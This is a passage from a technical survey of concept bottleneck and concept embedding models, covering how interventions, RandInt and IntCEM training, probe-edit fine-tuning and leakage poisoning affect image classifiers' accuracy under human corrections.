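| Confidence region | not applicable | 0.9630 | 0.9664 | 0.9657 | 0.9379 |

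No strategy is best everywhere, and many of the differences are tiny. The hard strategy, which takes the least account of what is plausible under the model, is usually at or near the top for species accuracy. The confidence region is more often best at predicting the remaining concepts correctly. The order of corrections also matters. With one Σ and concepts chosen at random, the empirical percentiles score higher than the confidence region, at 0.9013 versus 0.8963.

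The largest gaps are in the last column. Hoffmann and colleagues trained that model with hard-strategy interventions, and the empirical percentiles did worse there than in an ordinary CBM. This suggests that an edit's similarity to the training edits can matter more than its probability under the Gaussian. The similarity need not be exact, since the fixed percentiles did as well as the hard values. These results come from one dataset, and Hoffmann and colleagues advise testing the strategies on one's own data.

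Modelling the correlations seems worthwhile whichever strategy is best. With hard values, it raised the score from 0.9551 to between 0.9646 and 0.9680 in the models trained without interventions. It can also add little training time, since the added module took about 12 minutes to train, compared with two hours for the original CBM.

### How a concept embedding model works

A stochastic CBM still represents each concept by a single number. This is a handicap when the concepts leave out something that the label depends on, because f has no other source of information. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, give each concept a vector instead. They call the result a concept embedding model, or CEM. For an input x, it computes its output in five steps:

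1. A neural network turns x into a latent code h, a vector that summarises the input. For photographs, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues use a standard image network, ResNet-34.
2. For each concept i, two small layers compute a positive embedding, c⁺ᵢ = a(W⁺ᵢh + b⁺ᵢ), and a negative one, c⁻ᵢ = a(W⁻ᵢh + b⁻ᵢ). The W's and b's are learned, and a is a leaky ReLU, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and shrinks negative ones.
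3. A scoring function reads both embeddings and outputs the probability pᵢ that the concept is present. It is a single linear layer followed by a sigmoid, and all concepts share it.
4. The model mixes the two embeddings in proportion to this probability:

   ĉᵢ = pᵢ · c⁺ᵢ + (1 − pᵢ) · c⁻ᵢ

5. It joins the mixed vectors of all the concepts end to end, and a linear label predictor f computes the label from the result.

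With k concepts and m numbers per embedding, the bottleneck has k·m numbers. The bird classifier has 112 concepts with 16 numbers each, or 1,792 in total. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that about 8 to 16 numbers per embedding were enough on their image datasets. They also found that a training epoch took less than 10% longer than for an ordinary CBM.

The whole model trains at once, on the sum of a label loss and a concept loss. The concept loss compares each pᵢ with the true concept value, and a factor α sets its weight:

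loss = label loss + α · concept loss

Without the concept loss, nothing would tie the positive embedding of "black wings" to birds with black wings.

The layers that produce the embeddings are fixed after training, but their outputs depend on h, so two birds with black wings usually have different positive embeddings for that concept. The vector for "black wings" can therefore encode how black the wings are, or something else about the bird that helps f.

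To intervene, the user sets pᵢ to 1 or 0. Suppose that m = 2 and that, for some photograph, the embeddings for "black wings" are c⁺ = (2, 0) and c⁻ = (0, 1). The scoring function gives a probability of 0.1, so f receives

0.1 · (2, 0) + 0.9 · (0, 1) = (0.2, 0.9)

The user sees that the wings are black and sets the probability to 1. The mixture becomes 1 · (2, 0) + 0 · (0, 1) = (2, 0). The intervention has replaced both numbers with values that the network computed for this photograph.

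*Learning to Receive Help* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Weller and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up by the same group, points out that an ordinary CBM does the same thing with constant one-dimensional embeddings, c⁺ = [1] and c⁻ = [0]. Koh and colleagues' percentiles fit the same pattern, with the 95th percentile as c⁺ and the 5th as c⁻. A CEM instead learns the two embeddings and adapts them to the input.

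### Why the swapped embedding is more familiar, but not guaranteed to be

The user could instead edit the example by overwriting the vector with a constant that stands for "present", such as (1, 1). For this photograph, every mixture of the two embeddings has the form (2p, 1 − p), and no value of p gives (1, 1). The positive layer might never produce (1, 1) for any photograph, in which case f would not have learned how to handle it during training.

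The swapped vector (2, 0), by contrast, is an output of the positive layer. Whenever the model assigns a probability near 1 to a concept during training, the mixture is almost exactly the positive embedding, so f regularly trains on outputs of this layer. A user who writes in a constant also has to guess how large the numbers should be. Swapping avoids this because the positive layer produces numbers of the size that f receives when the concept is present.

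Plots of the embeddings lend some support to this. For the concept "has white wings", Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues projected the mixed vectors for test photographs onto a plane and found two clear clusters, one for birds with white wings and one for birds without. However, they plotted only natural vectors, so the plots don't test whether a swapped vector lands in or near the cluster for "present", as it should if the method works as intended.

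There are reasons to think that it sometimes won't. f is trained mostly on positive embeddings from photographs in which the model detected the concept. An intervention takes the positive embedding from a photograph in which the model failed to detect it, and h may be quite different there. In training, such an embedding enters the mixture with a weight of only 0.1, and the same weight scales how much the label loss adjusts it. Neither f nor the positive layer therefore gets much training on this case unless the training includes simulated interventions, as with RandInt, which the next section explains.

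The swapped state is also hard to reach naturally. The scoring function computes p from the two embeddings. For (2, 0) and (0, 1), p is 0.1, so any input that produced this pair would lead to (0.2, 0.9). To get near (2, 0) without an intervention, the model would need an input with a similar positive embedding but a negative embedding different enough to bring p close to 1, and there may be many such inputs or none.

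Even a vector that looks ordinary by itself may not fit the embeddings of the other concepts, which stay unchanged, and a CEM has no covariance matrix to adjust them. Like Koh and colleagues, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues correct mutually exclusive bird attributes together, but this doesn't help with looser correlations, such as that between a yellow body and a yellow crown.

The embeddings can carry information that conflicts with the correction. This is clearest in a synthetic task where the label is 1 if exactly one of two concepts is present. A linear f can't compute this label from two scalar concepts, and ordinary CBMs are only about 51% accurate. The CEM also has a linear f, yet its accuracy is 99%. If each concept had one constant vector for "present" and another for "absent", f would still fail, because its score would again be a sum of one term per concept. The embedding of at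 least one concept must therefore contain something besides that concept's value. This is a form of leakage, and a swap won't necessarily remove it.

*V-CEM* (De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2025) also traces a weakness of CEMs to the embedding still depending on the input after a person intervenes. For each concept, this variant learns one constant centre for "present" and another for "absent". During training, a penalty pulls the embeddings of ordinary inputs towards the appropriate centre. An intervention replaces the embedding with the centre for the chosen value.

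Writing a constant into a network can therefore be reasonable, provided that training has clustered the natural states around it. On ordinary test data, the penalty reduced performance little or not at all. De Santis and colleagues' variant matched the CEM at 64.5% on a task with photographs of faces, did better on adding handwritten digits (73.1% to 69.8%), and scored half a point lower on restaurant reviews, a difference well within the variation between runs. A later section compares the two on unusual inputs.

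### Accuracy before any intervention

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared the CEM with three kinds of CBM, all trained jointly and built on the same image network:

- A Boolean CBM rounds each concept's probability to 0 or 1 before f receives it.
- A Fuzzy CBM passes on the probability itself.
- A Hybrid CBM passes on the probabilities plus extra numbers that have no concept labels, enough to make its bottleneck as large as the CEM's.

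The researchers chose two image datasets that differ in how much the concepts reveal about the class. In the bird data, the concepts describe each species about as fully as f requires. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities' faces with labelled attributes. The researchers took eight of these attributes and made each combination a class, giving 256 classes, but supplied only six of the eight as concepts. Knowing all six therefore still leaves four possible classes.

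| Test accuracy | Boolean CBM | Fuzzy CBM | Hybrid CBM | CEM | Same network without concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 67.1% | 73.0% | 70.7% | 77.1% | 73.4% |
| CelebA | 24.2% | 25.1% | 30.2% | 30.6% | 26.8% |

On CelebA, the two models with large bottlenecks, the Hybrid CBM and the CEM, beat the two with scalar concepts, as expected, since two of the relevant attributes have no concept of their own. The difference between the Hybrid CBM and the CEM is within the margin of error. On the bird dataset, the CEM has the highest average, but the Hybrid CBM's results varied so much between training runs that its 95% confidence interval is 64% to 78%.

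The advantage on birds may also depend on the experimental setup. With a smaller image network, Vandenhirtz and colleagues measured 69.6% accuracy for a CEM trained without RandInt, 67.7% for a CBM with binary concepts, and 69.9% for their own stochastic CBM with a covariance matrix for each image. Accuracy alone is therefore a fairly weak reason to prefer embeddings when the concepts are complete.

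### Correct interventions

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues simulated a knowledgeable user by setting randomly chosen concepts to their true values, increasing the number of corrections step by step. On the bird data, they corrected attributes in 28 groups.

The CEM responded strongly to interventions on both datasets. On CelebA, it ended up well ahead of the scalar models, which improved only mildly, even with sequential or independent training. Even with correct values for six concepts, a scalar model can't tell the remaining four classes apart. In a CEM, each positive or negative embedding can still carry information from the photograph about the two missing attributes, and f can use this after the swap. This dependence on the input helps here, although it also makes a swap less reliable.

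On the bird dataset, however, fuzzy CBMs tended to gain more from correct interventions than the CEM did, except with sequential training. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) also reports that a CEM gains less than a CBM when both receive the true concepts.

Scalar models have an advantage on the bird data in this test because all photographs of a species share one set of concept labels. Correcting every attribute therefore comes close to giving the model the species, which leaves little for an embedding to add. Koh and colleagues describe intervention results on these data as optimistic. A real user would describe the bird in front of her, which may differ from others of its species.

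Vandenhirtz and colleagues also report that interventions helped their CEM less than their stochastic CBMs. They left out RandInt so that no method in the comparison was trained for interventions. This is a fair test of the architectures, but it is weaker evidence about the CEM as its designers intended it, since Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that a CEM responds much less to interventions without RandInt.

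### Why interventions hardly move Hybrid CBMs

The Hybrid CBM predicted concepts about as accurately as the other models, and its label accuracy was competitive before any intervention. But correcting its concepts barely changed that accuracy, and after several corrections even the scalar models overtook it.

This is unsurprising given the sizes of the bottlenecks. The Hybrid CBM for birds has 1,792 numbers in its bottleneck, of which 112 are concepts. If a user corrects every concept, the other 1,680 stay unchanged. On CelebA, 90 of 96 stay unchanged. These numbers have no concept labels, so training shapes them only to help predict the task label, and f can learn to rely on them and largely ignore the concepts. If they indicate that the bird is a cardinal, changing "red wing" to "black wing" alters only a small part of the evidence, and f may still predict a cardinal.

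The extra numbers are thus a side channel that an ordinary bottleneck would exclude. The Hybrid CBM still hardly responded to corrections when Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues used logits instead of probabilities, so the format of the correction doesn't explain the weak response. Adding RandInt also didn't bring the Hybrid CBM up to the level of the CEM.

Every number in a CEM's bottleneck belongs to some concept, so interventions can change all of them. A swap for "black wing" replaces all 16 of that concept's numbers, and a user who corrects every concept sets the mixture for each one. This doesn't close the side channel entirely, since the replacement vectors also depend on the input.

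### Incorrect interventions

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also set concepts to the wrong values, because people can make mistakes when they intervene. The Boolean and Fuzzy CBMs lost accuracy quickly. The CEM tolerated a few errors but lost accuracy as they accumulated, while the Hybrid CBM's accuracy hardly changed. The researchers consider the CEM's behaviour a strength, and suggest that even the wrong embedding contains information about the label that f can use.

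*Concept Labels Are Not Enough* treats a similar observation as a sign of a problem. On this view, a model that bases its prediction on the concepts should fail when they are all false, and one that still does well must be getting the answer from somewhere else. The paper's own model, LDCBM, is designed to leave fewer ways for information to reach f other than through the concepts. On the birds, LDCBM gained nearly as much accuracy as a CBM when given true concept values, and it lost more accuracy than a CEM when every concept was wrong.

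Both readings can be right for different uses. A birdwatcher who occasionally mistakes brown for black is better off with a model that tolerates the error. A researcher who asks what the model would predict if it represented the wings as black wants the concept to determine the answer, so tolerance means that the edit has only partly taken effect. A model can also tolerate errors simply by not responding to corrections, right or wrong, as the Hybrid CBM shows. The case for the CEM is therefore strongest on CelebA, where it tolerated a few errors and also gained the most from correct values.

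## Training a model to expect interventions

A label predictor is likely to handle an edited state badly if its training contained nothing similar. One remedy is to change the edit so that the result resembles states the model already produces. Another is to keep the edit and train the model on edited states, so that the later layers learn to handle them. Strictly speaking, only the first remedy puts the edited state in-distribution, because under the second it may be just as unlike the model's natural states as before.

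### RandInt

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues designed a training method called RandInt for their concept embedding model (CEM), which mixes a positive and a negative embedding for each concept. RandInt simulates a user who corrects random concepts while the model is still training. For each concept in each training example, it works as follows:

1. The model computes the embeddings c⁺ and c⁻ and the concept's probability p as usual.
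2. With probability p_int, RandInt replaces p with the concept's true value, 1 or 0. Otherwise it leaves p alone.
3. The model mixes the embeddings with whichever value results, and passes the mixture to the label predictor f.

RandInt also changes how the label loss updates each embedding. The label loss normally adjusts each embedding in proportion to its weight in the mixture. If the model gives a black-winged bird a black-wing probability of 0.1, the positive embedding receives only a tenth of the gradient. Both embeddings also receive some gradient through p, which depends on them. When RandInt sets p to 1, the positive embedding receives the full gradient. The negative embedding receives nothing from the label loss, because its weight is 0 and p is now a constant. The concept loss still updates both.

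With p_int = 0.25, the average weight on the positive embedding in this example rises from 0.1 to 0.25 · 1 + 0.75 · 0.1 = 0.325.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compare RandInt to dropout, which switches off random units during training so that the final network resembles an average over many smaller ones. RandInt picks a random set of concepts to replace, and k concepts allow 2ᵏ such sets. On this view, RandInt trains an average over 2ᵏ related CEMs that differ in which embeddings can receive gradients from the label loss.

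At p_int = 0.25, RandInt replaces 28 of the 112 bird concepts on average, with a standard deviation of about 4.6. The chance of replacing all 112 at once is 0.25¹¹², or about 4 × 10⁻⁶⁸, and the chance of replacing half or more is about 1 in 90 million. Training involves at most about 1.8 million draws (300 passes through some 6,000 photographs), so it will almost certainly never include a draw that replaces half or more of the concepts.

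This is less serious than it sounds, for two reasons. When a model predicts a concept correctly and confidently, p is already close to the true value, so an uncorrected bottleneck can be close to a fully corrected one. And because f is linear, its score for a species is a sum with one term per concept, so the weight it learns for the swapped "black wings" embedding stays the same however many other concepts the user corrects.

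Independent draws match user corrections less well in these bird experiments, where users correct a whole group of mutually exclusive attributes at once. There are 28 groups, with four attributes each on average. RandInt replaces all the attributes in a group of four together only once in 256 draws on average.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained CEMs on the bird data with different values of p_int. Higher values slightly reduced accuracy without interventions but made interventions considerably more effective, an improvement that levelled off at a p_int of around 0.25. Without RandInt, a CEM responds much less to corrections. RandInt adds almost nothing to training time because it only applies a random mask to the probabilities.

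None of these experiments measured whether RandInt brings swapped embeddings closer to natural ones. Training indirectly pushes them somewhat closer, since the same linear f has to work with both. But the label loss doesn't penalize differences that f ignores, and no other term in the training loss encourages similarity. RandInt is therefore best understood as a way to make the model robust to swaps, though it may also make the swapped embeddings more realistic.

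### Why RandInt does less for scalar concepts

RandInt can also be used to train an ordinary concept bottleneck model (CBM), by replacing a predicted concept value, such as 0.7, with the true value, such as 1. When Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tried this, corrections became slightly more effective on the bird data and less effective on CelebA.

Their explanation is that in a CEM, the gradient of the label loss still reaches the embedding that RandInt selected and can improve it, because that embedding is an output of the network. In a scalar model, the replacement is a fixed number, so only f can adapt.

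What f learns depends on how fully the concepts determine the label. If they determine it completely, as they nearly do for birds, RandInt with p_int close to 1 amounts to independent training, which also makes corrections more effective. If the concepts are incomplete, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues expect RandInt to act like dropout and make f rely less on any one concept.

RandInt supplies correct information, but it may also remove information, as dropout does, by erasing leakage. A jointly trained scalar model can use the difference between 0.7 and 0.9 to encode information about the label that the concepts leave out. Replacing both numbers with 1 erases that information. On CelebA, where two relevant attributes have no concept of their own, f needs some of what is erased. This explanation fits the results, but the experiments didn't test it.

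### IntCEM

In their follow-up, *Learning to Receive Help*, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues identify two weaknesses in RandInt. It penalises a wrong label equally whether the model has received one correction or fifty, so it doesn't train the model to do better with more corrections. It also treats all concepts as equally likely to be corrected, whereas a sensible user would start with the most informative ones.

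Their intervention-aware CEM, or IntCEM, keeps the architecture and adds a small network called a policy. The policy takes the current bottleneck and a list of the concepts already corrected, and outputs a probability for each concept (or group) that could come next. A training step then runs as follows:

1. Correct a random initial set, choosing each group with probability 0.25.
2. Draw a number T of further corrections. The maximum starts at 2 and grows to 6 as training proceeds.
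3. Sample the next concept from the policy, give it its true value, and recompute the bottleneck. Repeat until there are T corrections.
4. Predict the label from the bottleneck before and after this series, and combine the two losses:

   (loss before + γᵀ · loss after) / (1 + γᵀ)

With γ = 1.1, the value the researchers use, the later prediction carries 52% of the weight after one correction and 64% after six.

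A separate loss trains the policy to imitate an oracle. Since the true label is known during training, the oracle can try every remaining concept and pick the one whose correction most raises the probability of that label. The label loss also trains the policy, using a method that lets gradients pass through a random choice. After training, the policy can suggest to a user which concept to check next.

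The table compares IntCEM with a CEM trained with RandInt. The middle row for each dataset shows an IntCEM trained with random corrections instead of corrections chosen by a learned policy. In all cases, the simulated user corrects concepts in random order.

| Test accuracy by share of concept groups corrected | 25% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds: CEM with RandInt | 84.1% | 89.7% | 96.8% |
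| Birds: IntCEM without a learned policy | 88.5% | 95.9% | 99.9% |
| Birds: IntCEM | 88.5% | 96.1% | 99.9% |
| CelebA: CEM with RandInt | 33.3% | 38.8% | 48.1% |
| CelebA: IntCEM without a learned policy | 33.5% | 40.7% | 53.4% |
| CelebA: IntCEM | 42.3% | 52.0% | 70.0% |

On birds, IntCEM is about one point less accurate than the CEM before any correction (78.0% against 79.0%), but it soon catches up as groups are corrected. With half the groups corrected in random order, it is nearly as accurate as the CEM is when the oracle, which knows the label, chooses the order.

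The learned policy explains almost none of the improvement on birds when users correct at random, as the two IntCEM rows show. The heavier penalty doesn't seem to explain much either, because Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found little change on the bird data when they varied γ between 0.5 and 2, even though a γ below 1 makes the penalty lighter after more corrections. The length of the series matters more, since accuracy rose more slowly with each user correction when they allowed only one correction after the initial set. Drawing whole groups may also have helped, because the simulated user corrects whole groups too.

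On CelebA, by contrast, most of the improvement disappears without the learned policy. This may be due more to the imitation loss than to the order of the corrections. The oracle's choices depend on the true label, so a policy can imitate them well only if the bottleneck contains information about that label. Consistent with this, IntCEM's accuracy before any correction was 38.1% with a heavy weight on the imitation loss and 30.7% with a light one.

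When given all six true concept values on CelebA, scalar models reach only about 30% accuracy, while IntCEM reaches 70%. IntCEM's swapped embeddings must therefore carry a good deal of information about the two unlabelled attributes. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues measured how much each concept's representation reveals about other concepts, and IntCEM scored higher than the CEM on four of five tasks. They suggest that such leakage may be a healthy by-product of richer representations, which is reasonable if the aim is an accurate label.

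IntCEM is also more vulnerable to mistakes. A CEM tolerates a few wrong corrections, but IntCEM's accuracy falls sharply after only a handful, and faster when the mistakes are on the concepts that the policy selects. The researchers attribute this to training in which every correction is right. RandInt also uses only true values, so IntCEM is presumably more vulnerable because its training rewards a response to corrections more strongly. IntCEM also takes longer to train, at about 65 seconds per pass through the bird data compared with 41 for a CEM.

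Like RandInt, the method depends on embeddings. When Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues applied IntCEM's losses to scalar CBMs, the models with probabilities in the bottleneck didn't improve and sometimes got worse. Models with logits there improved after many corrections, but their results varied widely between training runs.

### Fine-tuning a network that has no bottleneck

An ordinary network has no embeddings to swap. Laguna and colleagues' probe edit instead searches for an activation z′ that stays close to the original activation z and makes a probe predict the requested concept values. The network's later layers may never have processed an activation like z′.

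Laguna and colleagues measure how much such edits help with a quantity they call intervenability. Let r be the part of the network after the edited layer, y the true label and ℓ the label loss. Then intervenability is

E[ ℓ(r(z), y) − ℓ(r(z′), y) ]

The expectation E averages over the data and a rule for correcting concepts, such as setting a random subset to their true values. If the corrections reduce the average loss from 0.9 to 0.6, intervenability is 0.3.

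A low value isn't always a fault. Laguna and colleagues point out that a network needn't use concepts that don't help predict the label. And if its activations already encode every concept almost perfectly, the true values add little information.

The formula is differentiable, so one can train a network to increase it. Doing only this would be unwise, because the network could also widen the gap by making worse predictions when nobody edits it. The researchers therefore add the ordinary label loss, ℓ(r(z), y), to the quantity they minimise. It cancels the first term of the intervenability formula and leaves only ℓ(r(z′), y), the loss after the edit. A more general version keeps both losses and weights them:

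(1 − β) · ℓ(r(z), y) + β · ℓ(r(z′), y)

This is a bilevel problem, meaning that one optimisation contains another. The outer one adjusts the network's weights, while the inner one searches for z′. Laguna and colleagues use β = 1 in their experiments and alternate between the two:

1. Compute z for a batch of examples and choose the concept values to request.
2. Search for z′ with the network and the probe held fixed.
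3. Pass z′ to the later layers and take a gradient step on their weights to reduce the label loss.

Training updates only the later layers. The loss could also train the earlier layers, since the search for z′ starts from the z they produce, but changing them would alter z, and refitting the probe to match would add a third level of optimisation. With β = 1, no term depends on the unedited prediction, and Laguna and colleagues leave the earlier layers and the probe fixed, which also keeps the activations usable for other tasks.

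Fine-tuning therefore does not make the edited activations more realistic. The edited activation z′ depends on z, the probe, the requested values and the search settings, and fine-tuning changes none of these. For a given image and request, z′ is the same before and after fine-tuning. If it was far outside the natural distribution, it still is, and only the later layers' response to it changes.

### What fine-tuning achieved

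Laguna and colleagues fine-tuned on the validation set alone, so the large training set needs no concept labels. They began with synthetic data in which 30 concepts fully determine the label. Edits improved the untuned network's predictions, but much less than corrections improved a CBM's. Fine-tuning nearly closed this gap. Edits still had a clear effect when the researchers used only 0.5% of the validation set, about 50 examples.

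In a second version of the data, the concepts leave out part of what determines the label. The untuned network already outperformed the CBM on this data, and fine-tuning made edits more effective while preserving that lead. Two other methods used the same concept labels. One trained the network to predict the concepts as well as the label, and the other appended the concept values to the activation. Neither made the network respond to edits as well as the untuned one did. Training with edits thus seems to matter more than additional concept labels.

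On Animals with Attributes 2, a set of 37,322 animal photographs with 85 attributes, edits helped even the untuned network, and the fine-tuned one surpassed the CBM. This is a fairly easy test. All the methods reached an AUROC of at least 0.988 before any edit. (AUROC is the probability that a model scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.)

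Chest X-rays were harder. Laguna and colleagues used 54,276 images from the MIMIC-CXR collection, one per patient. The network had to predict whether there was any finding, and the concepts were 13 other attributes from the radiologists' reports, such as fractures. Supplying true concept values didn't improve the untuned network's predictions. After fine-tuning, edits helped, and the network outperformed the CBM. Its AUROC without edits also rose, from 0.789 to 0.808, so the later layers had not gotten worse at handling natural activations.

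The researchers suggest that the untuned network may not have relied much on these attributes. Fine-tuning made the edits work without changing the probe or the edited activations, so the corrected values must already have been present in z′ in some form that the original later layers didn't use. The probe's limited accuracy, an average AUROC of only about 0.74, therefore doesn't explain why the edits didn't work before fine-tuning.

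It is less clear how much the tuned network learned about X-rays. The label is whether a scan shows any finding, which presumably follows almost directly from a list of the scan's findings. The later layers could therefore do well by recovering the user's corrections from z′ and checking whether any of them is a 1. A harder test would use a label that depends less directly on the concepts.

A model may also learn to tolerate only the kind of edit used in training, as Hoffmann and colleagues' results with empirical percentiles suggest. Laguna and colleagues used one fixed rule to choose corrections throughout fine-tuning.

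### Training the edit instead of the network

A doctor using the fine-tuned network doesn't need to know how the original would have responded. But fine-tuning doesn't help a researcher who wants to explain the original, because it changes the layers she is studying. She has to keep the network fixed and improve the edit instead.

Grant and colleagues do this for distributed alignment search, which swaps rotated coordinates between inputs. Training normally adjusts the rotation until the network's output after a swap matches the hypothesised algorithm's prediction. The loss depends only on the output, so a state that produces the right answer through a hidden pathway also gets a low loss.

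They add the counterfactual latent loss, which Grant had introduced in earlier work. Suppose that an exchange should produce the activation of a bird with black wings and a long beak. The researcher collects natural activations from inputs with both properties and averages them to get a target, h*. For an edited activation ĥ, the loss is

L_CL = ½ · ‖ĥ − h*‖² − ½ · cos(ĥ, h*)

The first term penalises distance from the target, and the second rewards pointing in the same direction. Training minimises the output-based loss plus ε · L_CL, where ε is the weight given to naturalness.

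Grant and colleagues applied this to Boundless DAS on a Llama-based language model with 7 billion parameters. With small values of ε, the edited activations moved closer to the natural distribution, as measured by earth mover's distance, and the edits produced the intended output at least as often. At least some of the divergence was therefore unnecessary for the edits to work.

The researchers also tested a modified loss on synthetic data. This loss compares the edited state with the target only within the subspace that the alignment assigns to each feature. It also holds the target fixed when computing gradients, so training can't reduce the loss by moving the target towards the edited state. For the data, they placed ten classes on a grid, with two possible values for one feature and five for the other, and added 16 dimensions of noise. They then trained a small network to recognise the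 classes.

In this test, the modified loss replaced the output-based loss altogether. The earth mover's distance along the two features fell from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy on an evaluation with held-out classes was 99.9%, compared with 99.7% for the output-based loss. The alignment found the right coordinates without using the network's output. The modified loss also gave more accurate edits among the 30 alignments discussed earlier, which Grant and colleagues trained on either a tightly packed or a widely spaced cluster of classes and tested on the other.

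This approach makes edited states more natural without changing how well the network tolerates unnatural ones, whereas Laguna and colleagues' fine-tuning does the reverse. It requires labels for the relevant features and natural examples of the combination that the edit is supposed to produce. Another drawback is that the loss reduces harmless divergence along with the harmful kind. Grant and colleagues stress that a smaller divergence makes hidden pathways less likely but doesn't rule them out.

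Another problem is that the target is an average of natural states, which may not itself be natural. In the small network that Grant and colleagues used to illustrate hidden pathways, the target for class A would be halfway between the class's two natural states. The network doesn't classify that point as A, so an edit that reached the target exactly would fail. The combined loss offers some protection, because its output-based term penalises edits that lead to the wrong class. The modified loss has no such term when used alone, and the researchers have tested it only on synthetic data.

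## Concept embeddings on unusual inputs

The interventions so far started from ordinary inputs, so only the edit could move a model's internal state out of distribution. A noisy photograph or an unfamiliar background can do this before any edit. A correction should then bring the bottleneck back towards states like those the label predictor was trained on.

A person may also help most on unusual inputs. For example, a doctor might see a fracture that the network misses in a noisy X-ray. In an ordinary concept bottleneck model (CBM), her correction sets the fracture concept to 1 whatever the X-ray looks like, but in a concept embedding model (CEM), it selects one of two vectors that the network computes from the noisy image.

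Suppose the positive embedding for "black wings" usually lies near (2, 0) for clean photographs. Noise gives the latent code h an unusual value, which the positive layer turns into (0.3, 6). When the user sets the concept's probability to 1, she selects the right embedding, but the label predictor f receives (0.3, 6) after learning its weights on vectors near (2, 0). RandInt, which swaps in true concept values at random during training, doesn't prepare f for this because its swapped embeddings come from ordinary training photographs.

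### Leakage poisoning

A CEM's embeddings depend on the photograph, which is useful because they can carry information that the concepts leave out. Information about the input or label is called leakage when it reaches the output through a concept's representation but isn't part of the concept's value.

*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage as the accuracy margin by which a model beats the best possible predictor that sees only the true concepts. If that predictor would reach 60% and the model reaches 70%, the leakage is 10 percentage points.

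Banerji et al. (2025) instead use two scores from information theory. The first measures how much more information a predicted concept contains about the label than its true value does. The second measures how much more information two predicted concepts contain about each other than their true values do. They report that these scores strongly predict how a model behaves under interventions.

*Measuring What Matters* reports both scores for one training run of each of four models. The CEM's score for leakage about the label was 0.098, nearly twice the ordinary CBM's 0.052. An energy-based CBM scored only 0.002, but it predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts, so a low score doesn't show that the concepts determine the label. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) likewise uses a CEM as its example of a highly leaky model and an independently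 trained CBM as its baseline with minimal leakage.

On ordinary images, leakage often makes predictions more accurate. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) examines its effect on unusual images. In "leakage poisoning", the leaked information becomes abnormal along with the input, stays in the bottleneck after a correction, and spoils the prediction.

The researchers trained models on clean photographs of birds and tested them on photographs with salt-and-pepper noise, which changes up to 10% of the colour values to their maximum or minimum. They plotted the CEM's bottlenecks with t-SNE, a method that tries to place similar vectors near each other on a plane. The clean and noisy photographs formed distinct groups, and stayed distinct after the researchers corrected all 112 concepts. Distances in a t-SNE plot are hard to interpret, so the plot is weak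 evidence about how far apart the groups were. But the fully corrected CEM was still significantly less accurate on noisy photographs than on clean ones, so the gap did affect predictions.

The scalar CBM behaved quite differently:

| Concept groups corrected | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM, clean photographs | 71.0% | 80.4% | 90.4% | 95.4% | 97.3% | 98.0% |
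| CBM, noisy photographs | 14.4% | 38.3% | 77.6% | 91.9% | 96.6% | 98.0% |

Once the user has corrected every concept, accuracy on clean and noisy photographs must be the same, because the bottleneck contains only her zeros and ones and f receives no information about the noise. By contrast, a CBM with a residual connection gives the label prediction a second route from the image. With every concept corrected, it reached 88.1% accuracy on clean photographs and only 50.3% on noisy ones.

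### Completeness-agnosticism and bounded intervenability

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues argue that a concept model should have two properties that are hard to combine. The first is that it should be completeness-agnostic, meaning its accuracy doesn't depend on which concepts had labels in training. Such a model predicts about as well with a few concepts as with a complete set. A set is complete if it contains all the information about the task label that the input does.

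Bounded intervenability sets a minimum for accuracy after a correction. Let S be any set of concepts and c_S their true values. For any distribution of test inputs, however unusual, the model should satisfy

E_test[ m(x, c_S, y) ] ≥ E_data[ P(y | c_S) ]

where m(x, c_S, y) is the probability that the corrected model gives to the true label y, and P(y | c_S) is the probability of that label given the corrected values alone, in ordinary data. In other words, a corrected model should do at least as well as an ideal predictor that ignores the image and uses only the corrections. With no corrections, this demands almost nothing, since guessing among 200 bird species succeeds about 0.5% of the time. With all 112 concepts corrected, it demands nearly perfect accuracy.

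Scalar CBMs respond well to corrections on unusual inputs, but they lose accuracy when the concept set is incomplete. When Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues supplied only 22 of the bird concepts, the CBM's accuracy on clean photographs fell from 71.0% to 56.5%, while the CEM's fell only from 76.7% to 74.4%. The CEM makes up for the missing concepts with other information from the photograph. A correction has to preserve this information for it to remain useful, but guaranteeing an in-distribution bottleneck for every input requires removing it.

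Removing leaked information can reduce accuracy even on ordinary inputs. On tasks with few concepts, jointly trained CBMs with logits in the bottleneck became less accurate as researchers corrected more concepts. Each correction presumably erased the information encoded in the logit's exact value, as RandInt can do with probabilities. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a penalty to discourage leakage during training, and its models become more accurate with each group of concepts that a user corrects.

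But the two demands conflict only if a model treats all inputs alike. It could instead let extra information through on ordinary inputs and block it on unusual ones.

### MixCEM

This is the idea behind the Mixture of Concept Embeddings Model, or MixCEM, which Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues propose. To recognise unusual inputs, it relies on something they observed in the CEM, whose concept predictions were much less certain on noisy photographs than on clean ones. For each concept, MixCEM computes its part of the bottleneck as follows:

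1. It has two global embeddings, e⁺ for "present" and e⁻ for "absent". Training learns them, and they are the same for every input.
2. From the photograph, it computes two residuals, r⁺ and r⁻, which adjust the global embeddings to this particular input. Each is a linear function of the image network's output.
3. A linear layer and a sigmoid, which all concepts share, turn e⁺ + r⁺ and e⁻ + r⁻ into the probability p that the concept is present.
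4. It shrinks the residuals according to how uncertain p is:

   c⁺ = e⁺ + (1 − H(p)) · r⁺
   c⁻ = e⁻ + (1 − H(p)) · r⁻

5. It mixes the two results as a CEM does, ĉ = p · c⁺ + (1 − p) · c⁻, and a linear f predicts the label from the mixtures of all the concepts.

H is the entropy of the prediction in bits:

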